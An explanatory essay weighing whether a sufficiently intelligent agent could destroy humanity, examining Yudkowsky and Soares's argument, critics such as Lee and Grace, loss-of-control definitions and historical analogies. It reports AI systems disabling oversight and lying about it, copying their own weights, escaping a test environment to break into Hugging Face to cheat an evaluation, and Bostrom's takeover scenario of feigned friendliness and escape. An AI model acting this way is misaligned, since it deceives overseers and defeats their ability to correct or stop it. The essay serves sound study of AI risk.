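# Could a single intelligent agent cause human extinction? The general argument and the demand for concrete pathways

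## What the dispute is about

The existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the underlying worry, that people might lose control of their machines, in the early decades of computing, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). One argument for the risk starts from the general claim that any sufficiently intelligent being could destroy humanity, without specifying a weapon or plan of attack. Some critics think this claim is false, or at least unsupported. Others think that even if it is true, it doesn't help in deciding what to guard against.

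On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a mathematician who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* includes both statements and reports that Coxon's thread drew tens of millions of views.

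*Here's how AI could kill us all*, an explainer from the news site Axios, describes two broad ways this could happen. People could turn very powerful AI into a weapon, or they could lose control of it. In the second case, a rogue system might evade oversight, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. It might then develop biological or chemical weapons, cripple infrastructure with a cyberattack, or centralise power until civilisation collapsed. The article hardly explains how any of these harms would lead to everyone's death. A cyberattack that took down the power grids would be a disaster, but it is unclear what would then kill the people who already live without mains electricity. A short explainer could hardly settle that, and this gap is a large part of what the two sides argue about.

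The public exchange also ran together two questions that need different evidence. Could some possible mind destroy humanity? And could an AI that people may actually build do so? The first question ranges over every mind that the laws of nature permit, including minds far beyond anything on a drawing board, with as much time and as many resources as one cares to imagine. It is easy to answer yes, and the yes commits nobody to a forecast. The second depends on what developers can build and when, what goals the system ends up with, which machines and accounts it can reach, and who is trying to stop it. A yes to the first does not carry over to the second, much as the physical possibility of a voyage to another star does not tell anyone whether a crew will leave this century. (A no would carry over: if no possible mind could do it, no built one could either.)

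Coxon and Hubinger were talking about systems they expect people to build soon. Coxon told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", because current models cannot outsmart people enough to cause it. He feared a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. A sceptic may accept much of this and still disagree about the timing. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank, grants that a system much smarter than humans would probably win a fight with them, but argues that nobody is close to building one and that policymakers should give most of their effort to more urgent problems. The judgement that nobody is close rested on the AI systems of mid-2025 and needs checking against later ones, but the concession about who would win does not depend on the date.

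### The terms

Extinction is the death of every human, or of so many that the survivors cannot sustain the species. A disaster that left a few dozen people scattered over several continents, who never met, would count. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers. Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of the ability to decide its own future, with or without deaths. For example, people might live long and comfortable lives under AI systems that ran every government and that nobody could overrule. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that an irreversible loss of control need not lead to extinction and could instead leave humanity completely marginalised.

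Public estimates of the danger often don't distinguish between these outcomes. AI researchers use p(doom) as shorthand for a person's best guess at the probability that AI brings about a doomsday. Axios points out that some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has given 99.99 percent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given 10 to 25 percent for "a catastrophic outcome", which is broader than extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has said 10 to 20 percent and calls all such figures gut feeling. In a reply to Coxon reproduced in LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026), Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote of "human extinction" or "similarly bad" outcomes. Because these estimates may describe different events, comparing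 them is a poor way to judge how much people disagree.

An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about goals, such as a program that is told to repair some software and then edits the code, runs the tests and edits again until they pass. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess. A system that outdid the leading physicist, general and diplomat at their own work would be a strong candidate.

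A misaligned system has goals that conflict with what its makers or users intended. Bengio and colleagues describe a game-playing agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A system that errs from ignorance usually improves as it becomes more competent, but a misaligned system may get worse, because it becomes better at pursuing the wrong goal. A United Nations expert panel drew this distinction in a brief of September 2026, which Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes at length.

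A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, with what capabilities, by what steps and against what defences. A hospital's threat model might describe a criminal gang that tricks a nurse into revealing a password, encrypts the patient records and demands a ransom, and it would list the backups that the gang would have to destroy first. The Axios list includes an attacker and some harms but omits most of the steps and nearly all of the defences.

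### Why extinction is a much higher bar than catastrophe

An event that killed 99 percent of the world's 8.2 billion people would leave 82 million alive, nearly as many as live in Germany. Killing 99.9 percent would leave 8.2 million, and killing 99.99 percent would leave 820,000. Each further step kills fewer people than the one before but is probably harder to bring about, because the remaining survivors tend to have some protection, such as living on a remote island or having a deep shelter and stored food.

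A global catastrophe requires far fewer deaths than extinction. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the research on what could kill everyone, cites one proposal that sets the threshold at 10 million deaths, about 0.12 percent of the people now alive, and another that sets it at a tenth of the world's population, or 820 million people. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 percent of humanity, according to estimates cited in the review. That was more than 10 million people, but nowhere near extinction.

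ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that to cause extinction, a disaster would have to kill virtually everyone across the very wide range of environments people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce. People's ability to learn about the threat and respond to it would also have to be inadequate. Scholars disagree about even the standard example, an asteroid ten kilometres across, like the one most researchers blame for the end of the dinosaurs. It might kill everyone, but some think a few human populations would survive.

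The death toll could keep rising after the initial catastrophe, since survivors can starve in the following years or lose the means to keep their children alive. And if 82 million people survived but never rebuilt civilization, that would still be an existential catastrophe, so someone concerned with humanity's long-run prospects may not care very much exactly where the line for extinction falls.

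An agent also differs from an asteroid, which strikes once. An agent that wanted nobody left alive could keep looking for survivors. An agent might also cause extinction without wanting to. In the AI scenario that ÓhÉigeartaigh links most directly to extinction, a highly capable system alters the Earth's environment on a large scale, indifferent to whether humans survive. An agent may therefore be able to cause extinction more easily than an accident could. How much more easily depends partly on whether the agent could keep running after the people who supplied its electricity and spare parts had died.

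### The general claim and the two replies

The general claim is that any sufficiently intelligent being could destroy humanity, whatever means it chose. Its best-known proponents are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long advocated halting the development of superintelligence. The claim is about ability and leaves open whether such a being would want to destroy humanity. It also leaves open how intelligent the being must be. If "sufficiently intelligent" only means "intelligent enough to destroy humanity", the claim is true by definition and implies nothing about AI. It becomes substantial when its proponents add that systems people may build could reach the required level.

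One reply is that the claim is false, or that nobody has given good reason to believe it. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and the founder of AMI Labs, takes this side; Axios reports that he has called doom from AI "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". A low estimate contradicts the general claim only if it rests on doubt that intelligence confers so much power, though. A person may instead doubt that anyone will build the system, or expect its makers to notice the danger and stop in time.

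The other reply is that the claim, true or not, is too general to guide anyone. An official who plans for epidemics and an officer who guards a nuclear command system need to know what an attacker would have to do and where it could fail. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, took this approach when they examined specific routes to extinction one at a time. Bengio and colleagues give the complaint some support by listing the lack of detailed threat modelling among the main gaps in the evidence on loss of control. This gap is a problem for both sides, because routes that nobody has worked out in detail have not been ruled out.

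### Whether present systems could cause loss of control

More than 100 independent experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. In it, Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. They conclude that current systems show early signs of the relevant capabilities, "but not at levels that would enable loss of control". They report that experts disagree about future systems. Some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Both doubts are about AI that people may build, and are compatible with the claim that some possible mind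 could cause human extinction.

On their account, a system would need sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them against human control, and a deployment that gives it the necessary access. The general claim concerns only the capabilities, which include hiding behaviour from overseers, carrying out long plans, and surviving attempts to shut the system down. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In at least one study, a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) to a new server. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computers, and agents lost track of long tasks. The finding about long tasks is probably the most outdated, because the length of task that agents could manage had been doubling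 about every seven months since 2019.

The evidence behind these conclusions dates from before December 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, repeats that current capabilities are insufficient for loss of control, but it cites the Safety Report for this, so it adds little independent evidence.

In July 2026, during an evaluation at OpenAI, AI agents escaped their restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. They were trying to cheat on the evaluation, a goal that no developer had given them. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reviewed the incident for the United Nations. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and chairs the Safety Report, said that a misaligned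 goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

This does not directly contradict the Safety Report, because the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control more broadly, as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. People did stop the incident, so it does not meet the Report's stricter definition. But the incident weakens one reason for reassurance, since the Report had found only rudimentary forms of such behaviour, in specific laboratory settings. The Panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also declines to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

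In its August 2026 assessment, Anthropic still rated as low the risk that highly capable AI would initiate catastrophic harm by automating research and development. The company added that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds AI*.

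## The general argument from intelligence to extinction, premise by premise

Two books did the most to spread the argument behind the general claim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The two versions differ in detail, but their common core runs roughly like this:

1. Intelligence is the ability to predict events and steer them towards a chosen outcome.
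2. A being with a large enough lead in this ability would invent technology and devise strategies that its opponents could not match.
3. The technology and strategy would outweigh the being's initial lack of money, machines, weapons and allies.
4. So such a being could destroy humanity.

### From prediction to power

Premise 1 defines intelligence as the work of predicting and steering, whether or not the thing doing it resembles a brain. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster wheel have almost nothing in common inside, but both turn some other form of energy into motion. By this definition, the stock market is intelligent in a narrow way, since it predicts short-term share prices better than nearly any individual can.

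Prediction can be tested objectively, for example by scoring forecasters with the natural logarithm of the probability they assigned to what actually happened. If the sky is blue, a forecaster who gave that an 80 percent chance scores about −0.22, and one who gave it 1 percent scores about −4.6. Forecasters score best on average by reporting their true confidence, so two good predictors with the same information will tend to agree. Steering has no such test, because two equally skilled generals may have opposite goals. Premise 1 therefore implies nothing about what a highly intelligent being would want.

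Bostrom breaks premise 2 down into six abilities, which he calls cognitive superpowers. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 8*, a summary for an online reading group, lists them as improving one's own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. For example, a system could steal computers by hacking and gain human helpers through social manipulation. A system that began with one ability might use it to get others. One that is very good at AI research, for instance, might give itself better social skills. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. A program that could outdo any single human hacker would not qualify if the world's security firms and intelligence agencies could beat it by working together.

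No clever human could meet that standard, but an AI would have advantages that clever humans lack. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes several. The switches in a computer chip flip far faster than neurons fire, so a machine could in principle think thousands of times faster than a person. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page of the book's supplement, estimates that a superintelligence running on existing hardware would likely think at least 10,000 times faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it would do about 27 years of human thinking in a day. An AI could also copy itself in minutes, whereas a human expert takes decades to raise and train. It could hold far more in memory and share that memory among its copies, so the others would not have to relearn what one copy had learned.

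An AI would also have handicaps that few human conspirators have had. It would start out on hardware that belongs to someone else, and the owners could inspect it, switch it off or put it through thousands of tests.

Premise 3 is the step from the being's intelligence to its control over physical things. In Bostrom's scenario, as Grace summarises it, researchers build a system that gradually becomes the main source of its own improvement and may acquire whatever superpowers it lacked. It then makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and escapes human control if it needs to. Finally it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition. By then it would have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination.

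In the discussion beneath Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, roughly estimated how large a lead this would take. If a team with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times as productive, it would have the equivalent of 10 trillion dollars, still a modest fraction of the world's output. If it became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant thought this test too demanding, because a group that controlled the right small part of the world, such as its armies, would not need to outproduce the rest. Christiano answered that an economically dominant company was more likely to have its assets taken by force than to steal the world's resources and get away with it.

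He did accept that a sudden change could produce a decisive strategic advantage. If AI research abruptly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might end up with 90 percent. Premise 3 is therefore much more plausible if the lead opens up quickly and takes everyone else by surprise, because a slower change would give governments, which start with nearly all the resources, time to react.

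The general claim does not require world domination, since a system could destroy humanity and itself at the same time. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) introduces the weaker idea of a major strategic advantage, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. Its example is an AI that acts too early and kills "merely" hundreds of millions of people. Billions would survive, so a major strategic advantage requires less than the general claim does.

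### What "sufficiently intelligent" means

The conclusion is that "such a being", meaning one with a large enough lead, could destroy humanity. If "large enough" only means "large enough to succeed", the argument is as empty as the claim that any sufficiently strong person could lift the Eiffel Tower.

The essay *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* defines intelligence as the ability to choose what happens regardless of opposition, and concludes that building something more intelligent than all humans just is giving up control to it, with "no extra argument steps necessary". The conclusion follows from the definition, but the definition makes it much harder to know whether anyone is building such a thing. A higher score on a mathematics test shows that a new model has become better at mathematics, but it doesn't show that the model has become better at getting its way against the opposition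 of eight billion people.

The essay also argues, without relying on the definition, that small, consistent advantages compound. It uses the example of a team video game with ratings from 0 to about 14,000, and assumes that each additional 1,500 points of one player's skill triples the team's odds of winning. A player 12,000 points above an otherwise average match would then have odds of 3⁸ to 1, or 6,561 to 1. This is a substantive claim and could be wrong. The example also comes from a game in which both teams start with the same resources, so it offers little support for premise 3.

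Some of the confusion comes from the order of two phrases, "for every" and "there is". Let *w* stand for a set of circumstances, including the being's resources, its access to the world and the defences against it. Let *L* stand for a level of intelligence, and let *D(L, w)* mean that a being at level *L* could destroy humanity in circumstances *w*. Then the following two claims are different:

- For every *w* there is an *L* such that *D(L, w)*. Whatever the circumstances, some level of intelligence would be enough.
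- There is an *L* such that for every *w*, *D(L, w)*. A single level of intelligence would be enough in all circumstances.

The second claim implies the first, but not the reverse, just as every lock can have a key without any one key opening every lock. Even the first claim is false if it covers every conceivable circumstance, because a mind on a computer with no connections, whose output nobody ever reads, could not affect anything however intelligent it was. Similarly, "whatever means it chose" can only sensibly mean that the being would find some method that worked, not that any method would work.

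The argument about AI needs a more specific claim than either of these, namely that *D(L, w)* holds for a level that AI systems will actually reach and for the defences that will exist when they reach it. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer can change without any change in the AI. For instance, Sotala points out that the level of offensive biological capability that would pose a major risk depends on how good the world's biological defences are. The required intelligence can also be quite ordinary if the agent has enough access. Anyone with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war without being unusually clever.

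Writers also shift between levels of intelligence. Kraus quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's book as describing a superintelligence both as exceeding every human at almost every mental task and as "smarter than humanity collectively". The second level is much higher than the first. A system could be a better chemist than any chemist alive and still know less chemistry, and run far fewer experiments, than all the world's chemists combined. Evidence that companies will soon reach the first level is therefore only indirect evidence that they will reach the second.

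It's uncertain whether intelligence has levels in the sense the argument requires. The philosopher David Chalmers has considered the objection that intelligence may be a bundle of different abilities with no single overall measure. Bostrom replies that speed, at least, can be compared, since a mind that had the same thoughts as a human but a trillion times faster would clearly be ahead. This supports the idea that one mind can be ahead of another, but it doesn't establish how much speed would be enough.

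Supporters of the argument can reply that they do not need to find the threshold, because the outcome is easier to predict than the route. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from the book's supplement, argues that a smarter system's actions are harder to predict, but it is easier to predict that the system will get what it wants. Adler's *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses an ice cube in a cup of water to explain the book's distinction between "hard calls" about paths and "easy calls" about endpoints. Nobody can predict the movements of the molecules, but anyone can predict that the ice will melt. The point about prediction is fair, but the call about the ice is easy only because people know that the water is above freezing. If the cup were outdoors in a hard frost, the same call would be wrong. Someone who predicts that humanity would lose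 still needs grounds for thinking that the AI will be past the threshold, even if they don't know exactly where it lies.

### The limits of prediction and experiment

The journalist Timothy B. Lee objects to premise 3 more directly. In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, he accepts that AI may surpass human intelligence fairly soon, and he thinks people who dismiss this are complacent. But he doubts that greater intelligence would give an AI enough power over the physical world to kill everyone.

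Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and could then design living things to serve its purposes. Lee thinks living organisms may be too complex for any mind to understand fully or control, and he makes the same point about battles, elections and cultural change. Smarter scientists choose better experiments, but experiments take time and their results surprise even the best scientists. A rogue AI would also begin with far fewer resources than governments and large companies, which would not want to give up their power.

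Lee finds support for this in Yudkowsky and Soares's own book. They argue that engineers cannot predict what goals an AI will end up with, because training is more like growing something than crafting it. They compare training to evolution, and say of evolution's results that "you can't predict the specifics no matter how clever you are". Lee asks why a superintelligence would not face the same limit when predicting an organism or a society.

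In some systems, errors in measuring the present state grow exponentially, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. Suppose an error doubles every two days. Making the measurements a thousand times more accurate would then extend a reliable forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Making them a million times more accurate would extend it by about 40 days. More intelligence would help the forecaster use the measurements, but it could not recover information that nobody had collected.

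An agent doesn't always need a detailed forecast, though. A driver keeps a car on the road by correcting the steering as gusts of wind arrive, without predicting each one. Someone who drains a pond can be confident that every fish will die without predicting where each one will. Lee's examples, such as winning an election or designing an organism, require fairly precise control, and destruction may require less. Still, this only helps the general argument if some way of killing people works as reliably on a population spread over every continent as draining works on a pond.

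In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the point about experiments and begin by conceding part of it. Suppose a shopping trip takes three hours, two of them spent travelling on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the whole trip still takes 72 minutes, so it is only 2.5 times as fast. No vehicle could make the trip more than three times as fast, because the hour in the shop remains.

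The same arithmetic applies to research. If a ten-year project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments, a mind 10,000 times as fast would finish the thinking in about eight hours but still need the year for experiments. So most of the reply has to be about shortening that year.

They suggest several ways to do this. A smarter mind could get more out of existing data, or run simulations in place of physical tests. It could run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel instead of a few slow, reliable ones. It could use its first experiments to build faster laboratory tools. Where it was still uncertain, it could list its ten best guesses and build a device that would work under all of them.

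Yudkowsky and Soares's historical examples give this some support. The Human Genome Project was supposed to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and equipment. Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, and its famous test came with the solar eclipse of 1919. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers did not need to wait for the eclipse, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. When engineers built the GPS satellites, they programmed two clocks, one that relied on Einstein's theory and one that did not.

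I wouldn't want to rest much on these cases for biology.

Measuring an existing genome is easier than predicting how an altered organism will behave. A cell is also more complex than a planet's orbit, which is one of the simplest systems in nature. Preparing for every possibility works for two clocks or ten guesses, but 20 independent yes-or-no uncertainties produce more than a million combinations. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude only that the need for experiments is a weaker constraint than it seems. Kraus thinks their methods could produce very large speed-ups, but doubts that they would make the most ambitious inventions easy, especially for a system that is only moderately superhuman.

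*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, suggests how to make progress on this. Epoch AI says that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. It proposes choosing one technology and defining it precisely, stating assumptions about the number, speed and physical equipment of the AIs, and then estimating how long they would take to develop it. The only public example it knows of is Damon Binder's work on energy, which found that a simple solar power system built by abundant robot labour could double in size within weeks.

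If a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could develop the technology within a few years, then a billion smarter ones could too. A finding that expert-level AIs could not would be less informative, because smarter ones still might.

To defend premise 3, Yudkowsky and Soares would need to show that for at least one sufficiently destructive technology, the unavoidable experiments are short enough, or easy enough to hide, for an AI to finish them before people stop it. Lee would need to show that every such technology has a slow or conspicuous step that no amount of thinking can eliminate. His task is harder in one respect, because he has to cover technologies nobody has thought of yet. But the possibility of unknown technologies is not evidence that any of them would be quick to develop.

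### Whether AI risk reduces to the general claim

Suppose the general claim is true and some reachable level of intelligence would be enough to destroy humanity. AI would still cause human extinction only if someone built such a system, it had a motive to kill people or was indifferent to their survival, it had the opportunity to act, and nobody could stop it in time.

Shorter statements of the risk usually combine some of these conditions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes takeover risk as the risk that sufficiently advanced AI is both misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it. Because all the conditions have to hold, the disaster cannot be more likely than the least likely condition, as *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains. But there may be many ways to satisfy each condition. For example, an AI that failed to get money by one method could try another.

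People who accept the general claim often disagree about the argument's other premises. The Argument's review *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* agrees that a superintelligence with long-term goals could kill everyone, and compares human plans to contain one to five-year-olds plotting a cookie raid. But the reviewer thinks Yudkowsky and Soares barely argue for another premise they need, that nobody can build a superintelligence in the near term without giving it long-term goals of its own. Many people picture a much better version of ChatGPT that answers questions and has no goals of its own. The review also notes that companies are spending billions of dollars on agents that act independently, so they may not build a harmless question-answerer even if one is possible. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did more than answer questions, although their known aim, cheating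 on an evaluation, was short-term.

In *AI Survival Stories* (*Philosophy of AI*), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity might survive. They start from two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. By "extremely powerful" they mean having the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. This definition includes the general claim's conclusion, so whether AI will reach the required level depends entirely on the first premise. Each of their four survival stories denies one of the premises.

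| Survival story | What happens | Premise it denies | Main difficulty, according to Cappelen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | AI will become extremely powerful | Progress has been fast, and AI may help to improve AI |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | AI will become extremely powerful | Developers are in a race, and each gains by continuing |
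| Alignment | The systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity | Extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity | Humans and AI systems would compete for resources and control |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity | Every safeguard can fail, and small risks accumulate |

Someone can believe the general claim and still expect any of the first three stories to come true. A ban, for example, would work by keeping anyone from building the kind of being the claim describes. Lee's position is harder to place because he expects AI to become more intelligent than people but not powerful enough to kill everyone. He denies the premise that AI will become extremely powerful without expecting AI research itself to hit a barrier.

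Cappelen and colleagues point out that the alignment story does not require an AI to be a moral saint. The AI might only care about obscure mathematics, or leave for space. They call this "AI indifference", meaning that the AI has no reason to destroy humanity. An AI that was indifferent in the ordinary sense might still kill everyone as a side effect, if its mathematics required enough computers and it did not care what happened to the people using the land and electricity.

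Oversight is the one story that conflicts with the version of the general claim on which some level of intelligence is enough to destroy humanity in all circumstances. If that version is true, oversight would have to fail against any system at that level. But if the required level depends on the defences, better oversight can raise it. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that oversight could work forever, because they are considering the next few thousand years. A constant 0.1 percent chance of disaster each year comes to about 1 percent over a decade and about 63 percent over a thousand years.

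Cappelen and colleagues estimate the probability of doom by multiplying the chances that each of the four stories fails, given that the previous ones have failed. If each chance is 50 percent, the result is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent. For a pessimist who puts each chance at 90 percent, it is about 66 percent, and for an optimist who puts each at 10 percent, it is 0.01 percent. The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's. (The paper mistakenly gives this as the ratio of their survival probabilities, but the optimist's probability of survival is only about three times higher.) Cappelen and colleagues think a risk of at least 5 percent is hard to avoid. For example, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80 percent chance would need more than 75 percent confidence in alignment or oversight to get below 5 percent. The paper's definition of "destruction" also includes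 near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy, so the 5 percent is not an estimate of extinction alone.

AI could threaten humanity even if the general claim were false. Cappelen and colleagues describe a future in which millions of AIs, none of them smarter than a capable human, run large parts of the economy and control weapons systems. If those AIs came into conflict with people, they would be dangerous because of their numbers and the power people had already given them.

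## Comparisons with other species, conquerors and gifted individuals

No one has observed a conflict between a superintelligence and humanity, so both sides argue from cases they think are similar. An argument by analogy uses a source case with a known outcome to draw a conclusion about a target case with an unknown one. Anyone making such an argument has to show that the two cases share a feature that produced the outcome in the source case. Suppose thieves stole two red cars from the same street. A neighbour with a red car has no special reason to worry, because the colour probably had nothing to do with the thefts. But if both owners had left their keys in the ignition, and the neighbour does too, he has good reason to worry.

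The argument can still fail if the target has too little of the feature, or if something else in the target blocks the feature's effect (the neighbour may keep his car in a locked garage). In the comparisons below, the target is a conflict between humanity and a superintelligent AI, and the feature is usually greater intelligence. Another question is whether the source case really ended in extinction.

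### Humans and other species

The most common comparison is with the animals that humans have come to dominate. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* quotes Bostrom's version. Other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains, so the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on the gorillas. If machines became more intelligent than people, humanity's fate would depend on the machines in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. Another version uses rhinos, which could easily kill an unarmed person. People with no hostility toward rhinos have hunted several species nearly to extinction, largely because buyers wanted the horns.

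Gorillas still exist, so they are a better example of loss of control than of extinction. But about half of the world's megafauna species (the largest land animals) died out in the millennia after humans reached their habitats.

Intelligence may not explain these results. Freitas-Groff also quotes an objection from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written on AI risk, that chimpanzees are far cleverer than mice yet have never controlled what happens to mice. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, makes the same point about elephants, which do not control gnats. A species can also do enormous damage without intelligence. Cyanobacteria, which are single-celled, may have caused a mass extinction by setting off a global freeze. The comparison therefore works only if there is a threshold of intelligence that humans have passed and chimpanzees have not. There may well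 be one, but then the evidence for what happens beyond it comes from a single species.

Grace thinks humans were set apart mostly by sharing discoveries, which accumulate over generations, rather than by individual intelligence. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American of the 21st century. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes this to the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them, and to the banks and communications that let him deal with millions of strangers. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes a similar argument in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). His examples include European explorers who starved in places where local people had lived for generations, because the explorers had not inherited the local knowledge of how to find and prepare food.

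If Grace and Henrich are right, the gorilla comparison wrongly focuses on individual intelligence. A machine somewhat cleverer than a person would be in Alice's position unless it could also draw on a society's knowledge and cooperation. Grace uses the example of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It took about 100,000 people several years, even though John von Neumann, a mathematician of legendary ability, joined the work. Someone who expects a machine slightly cleverer than von Neumann to invent better weapons by itself is expecting one mind to outdo the work of about 100,000 people.

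But AI systems can learn from much of what people have written down, so they would not start in the Stone Age. Grace guesses that they would be better than people at absorbing this knowledge and at coordinating with one another. She concludes that the culture objection probably leaves AI systems at least as likely to outperform humans. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AIs at human level could win, because they could quickly come to rival humanity in population and resources. A hundred thousand copies of one capable system might do all the thinking that a project like the Manhattan Project needs, but they would still have to obtain the uranium.

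A society gives its members more than information. Bob can take a job, own a house and sign a contract, and Grace points out that people may refuse to let AI systems do these things. If an AI's owners keep everything it earns, it will struggle to build up power gradually. Some knowledge also exists only in habits or in the layout of a factory, so an AI could read the whole internet without learning it. People can decide in advance how much access to give AI systems, whereas the gorillas had no say in how humans evolved. But companies that want useful agents have reasons to give them a lot of access.

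The culture objection weakens the general claim more than it weakens the case for worrying about AI. It counts against the idea that one being's intelligence would be enough in any surroundings, but AI developers are releasing their systems into a society that has already accumulated most of the knowledge such a being would need.

Another problem with using extinct animals as a guide to conflict is that humans caused most extinctions as a side effect of doing something else. They cleared forests for farmland and carried rats and cats to islands whose birds had never met such predators. Freitas-Groff treats disease, predation and over-harvesting all as cases of a species expanding into an ecosystem without regard to its neighbours. This record supports the scenario in which an AI takes land or energy for its own purposes and is indifferent to the people who need them, but it is little evidence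 that a cleverer species tends to want the others dead.

People have had mixed results when they tried to exterminate a species. They have fought rats for centuries and cleared them from some islands, but rats still live on every continent except Antarctica. The animals that died out tended to be large and slow to breed, or to live in one small area. Humans breed slowly, as rhinos do, but they number in the billions and live almost everywhere, as rats do.

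### Small armies that defeated large empires

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, uses wars between humans as the comparison instead. In 1519 Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico with 600 men, 16 horses and 10 cannon, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, and two years later he captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro seized the Inca emperor Atahualpa with fewer than 200 men. In the same period Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, took several of the ports that controlled Indian Ocean trade. The invaders had better weapons and more experience of this kind of campaign, but they were far from home, quarrelled among themselves and knew little about the places they attacked. If a fairly small lead in technology and cunning was enough for them, a rogue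 AI might not need a very large lead.

Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, warned in the post that he was not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he had since read some history books and that his overall opinion had not changed.

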